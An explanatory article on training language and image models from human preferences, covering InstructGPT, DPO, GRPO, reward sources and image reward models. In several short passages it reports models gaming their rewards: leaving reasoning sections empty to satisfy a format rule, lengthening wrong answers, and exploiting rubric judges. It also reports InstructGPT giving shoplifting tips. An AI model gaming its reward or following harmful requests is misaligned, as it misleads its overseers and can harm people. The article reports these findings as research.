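Scores rose on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage. GPT-3 scored 61.4, the PPO model 71.1 and PPO-ptx 76.5. On DROP, scores fell, but most of the drop had already appeared in the supervised model, before reinforcement learning. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8 and PPO-ptx 15.2.

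PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining updates into PPO, recovered most of the lost few-shot performance. The team also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on its 1.3-billion-parameter model. It used the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raised the KL coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The reward on held-out prompts fell sharply, yet scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward.

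This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The pipeline computes the KL penalty only on responses to customers' prompts, and very few of those prompts resembled the benchmarks. Only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, for example. An update that improves the model's stories can also change how it translates French, but the penalty does not measure that change unless a customer asks for a translation. Raising the coefficient therefore limits the model's improvement on the prompts where the reward is useful and does little elsewhere. The pretraining term acts directly on a wide range of other text, and Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that the pretraining data was critical to the repair.

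The remedy doubled the training time, and the team warns that the pretraining text it adds can bring back undesirable behaviour. When the researchers trained for twice as many episodes, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP again fell slightly below GPT-3's.

### Judges who were not the users

The labellers who compared InstructGPT's answers had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to infer from the text alone what the customers wanted and why. The win rates therefore measure how well the model satisfied careful readers of the prompts, who may have wanted something different from the customers.

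The customers were also an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But both groups came from the same two hiring services, so this result rules out little beyond overfitting to individual labellers.

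Ouyang and colleagues reply that they aimed to show that the technique can align a model with a specific group for a specific application. They do not claim that they, their labellers or their customers are the right source of preferences, and they suggest training models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

The labellers' instructions also changed, from prioritising helpfulness during training to prioritising truthfulness and harmlessness during testing. This probably made the main comparisons harder for InstructGPT, because the judges applied a standard it had not been trained on. The two standards conflict on harmful requests, though rarely on requests for a story. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without being caught, InstructGPT offered several suggestions, while GPT-3 only produced more questions. The researchers describe this tendency to follow harmful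 instructions as perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They left refusals to later work because the right degree of caution depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

The instructions to labellers probably also affected answers to harmless questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The team had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspects that this taught the reward model to favour answers that hedge.

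### What the training cost

Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). The supervised model took 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so reinforcement learning added less than 2% to the compute used for pretraining. Since labellers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 over a hundred times larger, Ouyang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning was a better use of resources than training a bigger model, at least for their customers' tasks.

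Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. The second NeurIPS reviewer noted that this put the system out of reach of many researchers, particularly since the team had presumably repeated the process many times during development.

The data and code each team released therefore mattered. The NeurIPS meta-review found little technical novelty in the summarisation paper but expected its dataset to be very useful to others. Stiennon and colleagues published all their comparisons and code for running their smaller models, and Huang and colleagues later built their reproduction on that data. Ouyang and colleagues released neither InstructGPT's training data nor the code needed to repeat the main experiments.

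## Which parts have language-model developers since replaced?

Developers have found a replacement for each component of the pipeline. These replacements save memory, computation or human labour, but most have drawbacks.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning together. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective:

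1. Solving the formula for the optimal policy π* for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
2. Z is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z is the same in both, so it cancels.
3. The remaining difference goes into the reward model's loss, with π, the policy in training, in place of π*:

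loss = −log logistic[ β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) ]

Here A is the response the labeller preferred and B the one they rejected. The reward is β log(π / π_ref), so training the policy to predict the labellers' choices also moves it towards the optimum for the reward those choices imply. Training doesn't require sampling new responses or learning a value function. It still uses the reference model, and β still controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from it.

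At the start the policy equals the reference model, so it predicts 50% for every pair. If 73% of labellers would prefer the beach summary that mentions the young man's nerves, then with β = 0.1 the loss is lowest when the policy has multiplied the odds of that summary over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Across two 48-token summaries, this takes a change of only about 10% in each token's probability.

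Each DPO update makes the response the labeller preferred more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the policy currently assigns to the labeller making the opposite choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. On the Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human references 61% of the time and PPO's 57%.

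DPO's weakness is that its loss depends only on the odds between the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the only comparison in the data, the first response beats the second. Any policy that never writes the second response minimises the DPO loss, including one that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. PPO could not converge to that policy, because the KL penalty on the third response would be infinite.

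Real reference models rarely give a response zero probability, but a milder version of the problem appeared in a small simulation with eight possible responses per prompt. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparison data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such responses too highly, but PPO applies its KL penalty to every response the policy generates, which limited the effect.

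DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO, adds a penalty when the model being trained gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, chose it after PPO with a Polish reward model did not improve on DPO.

### DPO and PPO on the same data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO and PPO separately to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, including 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but nearly all of that difference came from one dataset, on which DPO had made the model much less safe.

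The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Using DPO throughout and changing only the dataset produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed best in all their tests, from dialogue to programming contests. They attribute its best results to normalising advantages, using large batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. Differences in tuning may explain why Rafailov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

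Another difference is that PPO learns from responses the current policy has just written, while DPO in its original form learns from a fixed set. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated this from the choice of algorithm by varying how often DPO received new responses. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained it separately on mathematics and on general instructions:

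| Method | New responses | Accuracy on Math500 (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO | once, before training | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO | every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1 | 75.2 |

AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions. Here GPT-4 judged the responses, and the scores were corrected for length. Fresh responses accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO, even when they were introduced only every ten updates. The mathematics scores of the methods with fresh responses are too close to rank. On a second instruction benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, GRPO beat fully online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4.

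In all the DPO runs, including the one on a fixed set, the preferences came from a reward model or an automatic answer checker. Online DPO, the best-performing form, requires generating responses and scoring them throughout training, so it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

It is less clear why fresh responses help so much. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data could explain the gap. Policies trained on fixed data became better at telling which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing good ones. This fits the example from Xu and colleagues, in which a policy ranks the only pair in the data correctly but mostly writes responses outside that pair.

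A separate reward model can also make better use of scarce labels. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a case where the true reward depends on only a few features of the response, and the two-stage method needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO. But they also show that online DPO can beat both methods when neither the reward model nor the policy is flexible enough to represent the true reward.

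### A group average in place of the value function

PPO's value function is usually another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), says such a network is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

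Suppose that a model writes four answers to a mathematics question, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.67 |
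| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.67 |

Every token in an answer then gets that answer's advantage, and the update uses the same clipped ratios as PPO.

The last column uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a closely related method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The first answer scored 1 and the others scored 0, 0 and 1, an average of one third, so the first answer's advantage is two thirds. This average serves as the baseline, and because it does not depend on the answer being compared, the gradient estimate stays unbiased. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leave-one-out advantages always equal the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by G/(G−1), where G is the group size. With four answers, the factor is 4/3.

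Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF never needed most of PPO's components. PPO was designed for agents that start from random behaviour, where gradient estimates are very noisy. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates are less noisy. In their experiments, PPO did best with λ = 1, the setting that relies least on the value function. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made little difference. A basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO.

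Without a value function, GRPO can't estimate which tokens deserve credit for the reward. If an answer has nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth, GRPO makes all ten less likely. Averaging over many samples partly corrects this, but *DeepSeekMath* reports better results when a reward model scored each step, which suggests that assigning credit more finely still helps.

Sampling a group of answers to each question also requires more generation. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Lanchantin and colleagues needed one right and one wrong answer to each question for their DPO runs, so they had to skip about half of their mathematics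 questions in each batch.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. With rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a question's update is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO, and to its square without the division. A question the model gets right once in 64 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.5 for one it gets right half the time. Other things being equal, the harder question therefore has a quarter of the easier one's weight under GRPO and a sixteenth without the division. A question the model gets wrong once in 64 attempts has the same standard deviation as one it gets right once, so the division favours very easy questions as much as very hard ones.

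Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias and also identify a length bias. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. The policy therefore learns to make its wrong answers longer. This may explain some of the growth in length that other researchers interpreted as deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions that cause these two biases and reasons about as well with fewer tokens.

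### Other sources of judgement

The cheapest way to replace labellers is to have a language model compare the outputs using written principles, which are all that people supply. Anthropic's constitutional AI is the best-known example. Rafailov and colleagues describe early uses of this approach for specific qualities such as harmlessness.

In tests by Ivison and colleagues, the best AI-labelled dataset brought the model to a score of 61.0 with about 61,000 comparisons, while the best human-labelled one reached 58.1 with about 159,000. But these datasets differ in more than who labelled them. For the top-scoring dataset, the AI rated each response on several qualities separately, and a human-labelled set built in a similar way reached 58.0 with only 9,000 comparisons. The closest match in the study is a pair of datasets from one project, AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4's labels gave 56.9 and human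 labels 56.2. The way developers asked for judgements may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model gave them.

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate requirements. For the beach post, it might give a weight of 0.5 to inventing no facts, 0.3 to mentioning that this is a first date and 0.2 to including the request for tips. A summary that meets the first two requirements but omits the request would score 0.8. The experiments in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) use a frozen 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether a response meets each requirement. The weighted verdicts add up to a single reward for a version of GRPO.

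Rubrics suit long answers with several identifiable requirements. The medical benchmark HealthBench, for instance, uses criteria written by physicians. *PaperGym* (2026), which applies rubrics to research plans, notes that each response needs several calls to the judge and that the policy can exploit whatever the judge overlooks. Scoring eight responses to one prompt against ten criteria would take 80 separate checks.

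Mathematics and code often need no judge, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, to avoid the errors of a learned reward model. Developers still have to choose the checker and the questions carefully. Lanchantin and colleagues used a checker that accepts 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. They excluded proofs, because comparing final answers cannot verify an argument, and multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess.

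A policy can also exploit the other rules used with a check, even when the check itself is correct. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model sometimes left its reasoning section empty, which still satisfied the format rule. When the researchers added a length reward, the model began to add more empty sections.

| Source of the reward | Suits | Main weakness |
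|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | tone, taste and contested judgements | slow and costly, and labellers disagree |
| AI comparisons under written principles | large numbers of ordinary requests | passes on the judge model's biases |
| Rubrics | long answers with several clear requirements | many checks, and blind to anything outside the criteria |
| Automatic checks | mathematics and code | needs a result that a program can verify |

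Developers can combine answer checkers with reward models. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a language model with an answer checker for mathematics and a reward model for general instructions. It did better on general instructions than a model trained with the reward model alone.

### Training without the KL penalty

GRPO originally kept the KL penalty but moved it from the reward to the loss, so it no longer affected the advantages. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) still includes the term. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models have since dropped it.

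Liu and colleagues give the clearest reason for dropping the KL penalty, which is that a program that checks answers is equally accurate however far the policy has moved, so the policy no longer has to stay near a reward model's training data. Dropping the penalty also removes the need for a reference model, which saves memory and computation. *DAPO* adds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

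But the argument covers only one of the penalty's two purposes. A checker does not stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and a checker for mathematics cannot detect that the model is getting worse at other tasks.

Experiments give reasons both to keep the penalty and to drop it. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty on a model that reads images and text. Without it, the model learned to reason faster and improved more, but its reasoning later began to decline, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. In the visual-spatial experiments, removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented it. The researchers suspect that this was specific to their task.

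The loss of variety shows up in pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training on checked answers usually raises pass@1 but can push pass@k for large k below the original model's. A policy that always writes the same correct answer scores as well as one that produces twenty different ones, so the reward does not encourage the model to keep more than one solution.

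In theory the KL penalty preserves variety among correct answers. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, the closed-form optimum multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. As the penalty's weight β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed.

In practice the penalty has not been enough. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k fell both with the usual penalty and without one. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) attributes the loss to sampling too few answers. A correct method that the model uses 1% of the time is missing from about 92% of groups of eight answers. When a group lacks it, training makes other methods more likely and that method less likely. Once the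 method is rare enough, it seldom returns.

The usual penalty does little to prevent this because training estimates it from the policy's own outputs, which no longer include the lost method. *The Choice of Divergence* gets better results with the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs, where the method still appears. Li and colleagues instead store varied solutions from the original model and train on them again when the policy becomes less likely to produce them. On six mathematics benchmarks, this gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than earlier training techniques.

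### Recipes that developers have published

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but changes most other parts. The developers first train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. When a program can check the result, the reward comes from rules or test cases.

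For other tasks, the team has replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which scores responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score responses as well as write them. According to the report, this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores. But a model that scores its own work may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

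The last stage merges more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model writes a response, and the loss measures the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the relevant specialist:

loss = sum over specialists i of w_i × KL(π ‖ π_i)

Here w_i is the weight of specialist i. This loss uses KL divergence to pull the policy towards its teachers, not to hold it near its starting point as InstructGPT's penalty did. Earlier versions of the method estimated the divergence from only the token the model had written, and used that estimate as the advantage in a policy gradient. The DeepSeek team compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, which takes more computation but makes training more stable.

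Bielik's developers kept more of the older approach. They dropped PPO but still used their reward model to select preference pairs for DPO-Positive. These two recipes are not evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models.

DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote remarks such as "wait" and checked its own work before this training. Qwen2.5 models, which are often used to reproduce R1-Zero, answered every test question without any special prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions paired with answers. If so, the models in those reproductions had in effect received supervised fine-tuning during pretraining.

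## Can preferences between images become a reward in the same way?

The training loss carries over to images almost unchanged. A person compares images made from the same prompt, and a network learns to score the chosen image higher, using the Bradley–Terry loss used for text reward models. The main differences are the scoring network and what a choice between two images expresses.

### Collecting choices between images

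The founding datasets date from 2023 and draw their preferences from very different sources. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the chat history of a Discord server where people generated images with Stable Diffusion through a bot. A user typed a prompt, usually received four images, and sent one back to the bot for refinement. The researchers counted that image as preferred to the others, without asking the user. They called the resulting scorer the Human Preference Score (HPS).

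Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) stayed closest to OpenAI's procedure in *ImageReward*. They took prompts written by real users, each with four to nine images, and hired annotators through a data-labelling company after testing how often candidates agreed with the researchers. An annotator rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether objects look right and are free of errors) and its overall quality, and flagged problems such as malformed limbs. The annotator then ranked the images, with some ties allowed, and the researchers trained the scorer on the rankings alone.

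Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) object in *Pick-a-Pic* that a hired annotator doesn't know what the person who wrote a prompt had in mind. They built a web application in which people generated images from their own prompts. The application showed two images at a time, and the user picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. In pilots, this format produced more engagement and better agreement than showing four images or forbidding ties. They trained a scorer, PickScore, on these choices.

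*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) went back to paid annotators, who had no special training in art. The annotators ranked groups of images that different generators had made from the same prompt, and some groups also included a real photograph.

| Dataset | Choices | Judges | Task | Agreement between people | Scorer's accuracy on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
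| HPS | 25,205 | 2,659 Discord users | pick one of two to four images | 63.5% | 43.5% (chance 26.1%) |
| ImageReward | 136,892 | hired annotators | rank four to nine images | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 | 4,375 users of the application | pick one of two, or a tie | 68.0% | 70.5% (chance 56.8%) |
| HPS v2 | 798,090 | 57 paid annotators and checkers | rank four to ten images | 78.1% | 83.3% |

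The HPS agreement figure comes from a separate test on 398 pairs of images. On the original task, people who tried to guess which image a Discord user had picked were right 42.0% of the time, slightly less often than the scorer. Chance is above 50% for Pick-a-Pic because a tie on one side earns half a point. The Pick-a-Pic row describes the training set used for PickScore. A later release has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

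PickScore predicts a user's choice between images slightly better than another person does. Kirstain and colleagues call its accuracy superhuman because their human experts matched the user's choice only 68.0% of the time, but these experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

A scorer's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree. Suppose that in every pair of images, 80 people in 100 prefer the same one. Two random people then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a scorer that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random person 80% of the time.

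The accuracies also depend heavily on how much the images differ in quality. HPS v2 pairs images from different generators, some much better than others. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with version 1.4. The scorer's accuracy was 98.8% on the first comparison and 72.0% on the second.

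Reinforcement learning requires the harder kind of judgement, because it compares images that one policy made from one prompt. ImageReward's images all came from Stable Diffusion, so its lower figures are probably a better guide here than the 83.3% for HPS v2.

### The same loss on a different network

Each of these scorers gives an image and its prompt a single number. PickScore also learns from ties by counting each one as half a vote for each image, so the loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. HPS extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four images. It divides e raised to the chosen image's score by the sum of e raised to the score of each image shown.

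The network is where image scorers depart from Stiennon and colleagues, who built their reward model from the same fine-tuned model that wrote the summaries. The founding image scorers do not start from the network that makes the images. HPS, PickScore and HPS v2 all start from CLIP, a vision-language model with one encoder for text and another for images. CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures from the internet, so that an image and its own caption produce similar vectors. The score is

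score = (text vector · image vector) × a learned scale

CLIP therefore produces a usable score of how well an image matches its prompt even before it is trained on human preferences. Fine-tuning on those preferences shifts the score towards how likely people are to choose the image. This takes little compute. Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

ImageReward starts from BLIP, which combines text and image features inside the network, and adds layers that output the score. It reached 65.1% accuracy when trained on about 8,000 prompts, compared with 63.0% for a version that used CLIP. It overfitted quickly, as InstructGPT's reward model had, and Xu and colleagues got the best results by freezing 70% of BLIP's layers. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts added 2.1 percentage points, or about 0.7 per doubling, which is somewhat less than the gain for summaries.

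A separate scorer can also miss details in the generator's images. HPS v2 takes images at 224 by 224 pixels, but Stable Diffusion generated its images for the dataset at 512 by 512. Small defects that vanish when an image is shrunk cannot affect the score.

### One choice for several qualities

A choice between two images combines at least three judgements: whether the image matches the prompt, whether it is beautiful, and whether it has defects. These can conflict, so annotators need instructions on which matters more. ImageReward's instructions usually put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt. In an example from the HPS v2 instructions, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and an image of a cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above one that is blurred and badly deformed.

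Summaries also have several qualities, but accuracy to the post was a central one, so a well-written summary of events that never happened would have been bad. An attractive image can be good under these rules even if it leaves out part of the prompt. The scorer learns this priority, and you can't tell from its single number which quality raised the score.

Two simpler scorers help to separate the qualities. The LAION aesthetic predictor measures only how attractive an image is. It is a linear model on CLIP's image vectors, trained on 176,000 human ratings of single images on a scale from 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues describe a version that uses a small neural network and learns from ratings of both real and generated images. Neither version takes the prompt as input. CLIP without preference training mainly measures how well the image matches the prompt.

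On HPS v2's test set, the aesthetic predictor picks the preferred image 76.8% of the time without using the prompt. ImageReward and CLIP, which do use it, score 74.0% and 65.1%. On Pick-a-Pic, CLIP scores 60.8% and the aesthetic predictor 56.8%, the same as chance. Annotators for HPS v2 often seem to have chosen images for their looks, while the users of Pick-a-Pic, who had written the prompts themselves, seem to have cared more about getting what they had asked for. The wide range of generators in HPS v2 probably also helps the aesthetic predictor, because a weak generator's images look bad whatever the prompt.

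### Rewards without comparisons

DDPO, an early method for applying reinforcement learning to diffusion models, used the aesthetic predictor itself as a reward, which requires only ratings, not comparisons. DDPO's developers also tried a reward that needs no human judgements of generated images. A vision-language model describes the image in words, and the reward measures how closely the description matches the prompt. If the prompt is "a fox playing chess", the description "a fox moving a chess piece" gets a higher reward than "a fox sitting at a table". Anything the description leaves out, such as an extra leg or an ugly background, has no effect on the reward.

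For some requirements a program can do the checking. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, give the formulas for two common scores:

object count: 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

legible text: the larger of 0 and 1 − (edit distance / length of the requested text)

An object detector finds the objects, and text-recognition software reads the lettering. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into the other. The length doesn't count spaces. If the prompt asks for four clocks and the image shows three, the image scores 0.75. A shop sign that should read "OPEN LATE" but has one wrong letter scores 0.875.

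These scores resemble the answer checkers used for mathematics, although the detector and the text reader are neural networks that make mistakes. Training on these scores can greatly improve the qualities they measure. Liu, He and Li (2026) report in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching models, raised one model's score on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. The model's accuracy in rendering text rose from 59% to 92%.

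Training on rules of this kind does little to make images more beautiful. In *CANDOR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) measured a publicly released model that had been trained with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval score. Training raised its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.94 and its ImageReward score from 0.91 to 1.12. But its aesthetic predictor score fell slightly, from 5.38 to 5.33, as did its HPS v2.1 score, from 0.283 to 0.280.

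### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) improved both the data and the network. Its dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes images from newer generators, along with high-quality photographs as examples of very good images for the scorer. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The researchers also added choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made on Discord.

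For training, they kept only the pairs where confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the pairs on which tastes differ. Stiennon and colleagues kept their low-confidence labels, but they also had far fewer comparisons to spare.

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a much larger vision-language model built on a language model. It also predicts a mean and a spread for each score to represent uncertainty. Most of the improvement came from changing the network. On the new test set, CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.9%. Without the predicted spread, the 7-billion-parameter version still reached 76.3%.

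Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, question whether a vision-language model is the right starting point for a reward model. Its image encoder learned to match pictures with captions, so it mostly captures what an image contains and much less about how the image looks. They argue that a model that can generate good images must have learned about composition and detail, so they built their reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, removing its last three layers and adding a small network that outputs a score. This returns to the approach of Stiennon and colleagues, who also built their reward model from a generative model.

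The accuracies of older and newer scorers, in per cent, are as follows:

| Scorer | HPSv3 test set | HPS v2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPS v2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
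| HPSv3, 2 billion parameters | 66.3 | 80.8 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| HPSv3, 7 billion parameters | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| DRM, about 2 billion parameters | 74.0 | 82.2 | 73.4 | 64.1 |

DRM beats the HPSv3 model of similar size on every test set and comes close to the one with 7 billion parameters. To check whether this performance came from what the generator had learned, Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights. That model reached 63.0% on the HPSv3 test set after three passes over the data, while the one initialized with the generator's weights reached 71.9% after one pass at the same image size.

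Zhang and colleagues trained DRM on images with varying amounts of added noise, so, unlike the OpenAI teams' reward models, it can also judge unfinished outputs. Its accuracy on the HPSv3 test set is 74.0% for clean images, 73.0% halfway through the noise schedule and 65.1% three quarters of the way towards pure noise.

The table also shows that scorers can become much less accurate on newer images. HPS v2's accuracy falls from 83.3% on its own test set to 65.3% on the newer one, where CLIP does slightly worse than chance. The older scorers were trained mostly on images from Stable Diffusion and other early generators. If a developer uses one of them to train a current model, the scorer has to rank images unlike those it was trained on, and this same situation leads to over-optimisation in text.

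On the ImageReward test set, by contrast, accuracy has barely improved. ImageReward scored 65.1% in 2023, the 2024 scorer MPS reached 67.5%, and the larger HPSv3 model scored 66.8%. Larger networks and datasets have helped much less with images from a single generator.

### Asking the generator to judge itself

Some researchers try to avoid human labels. Kim and Cho's method, SOLACE, adds noise to a newly generated image and measures how accurately the generator can predict that noise. The reward is minus the logarithm of the error, so it rises as the error falls. The idea is that a model trained on many captioned images should predict the noise more accurately when an image is realistic and matches the prompt.

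Lee and colleagues found this reasoning flawed because a plain image is easy to denoise whether or not it matches the prompt. Among images made from the same prompt, SOLACE's reward had a correlation of about −0.75 with complexity, measured by compressed file size. When one image followed the prompt better than another, the reward ranked the better one higher only 48% of the time on GenEval prompts and 51% on text-rendering prompts.

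Their own reward, CANDOR, compares the model's error when it denoises the image without the prompt and with it:

reward = log(error without the prompt) − log(error with the prompt)

Suppose the prompt asks for a crowded market and the generator produces a blank wall. The error might be 0.10 with or without the prompt, so CANDOR gives 0. For a picture of an actual market, the error might fall from 0.40 without the prompt to 0.30 with it, which gives 0.29. SOLACE would prefer the wall, because 0.10 is the smaller error. (In training, both methods combine the results from several noise levels.)

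CANDOR ranked the better image higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text rendering. Automatic checkers, not people, decided which image was better, so these figures are not comparable with the accuracies of the preference models. The figures are not very high, but training averages over many comparisons, so even a weak signal can help if its errors are not all in the same direction.

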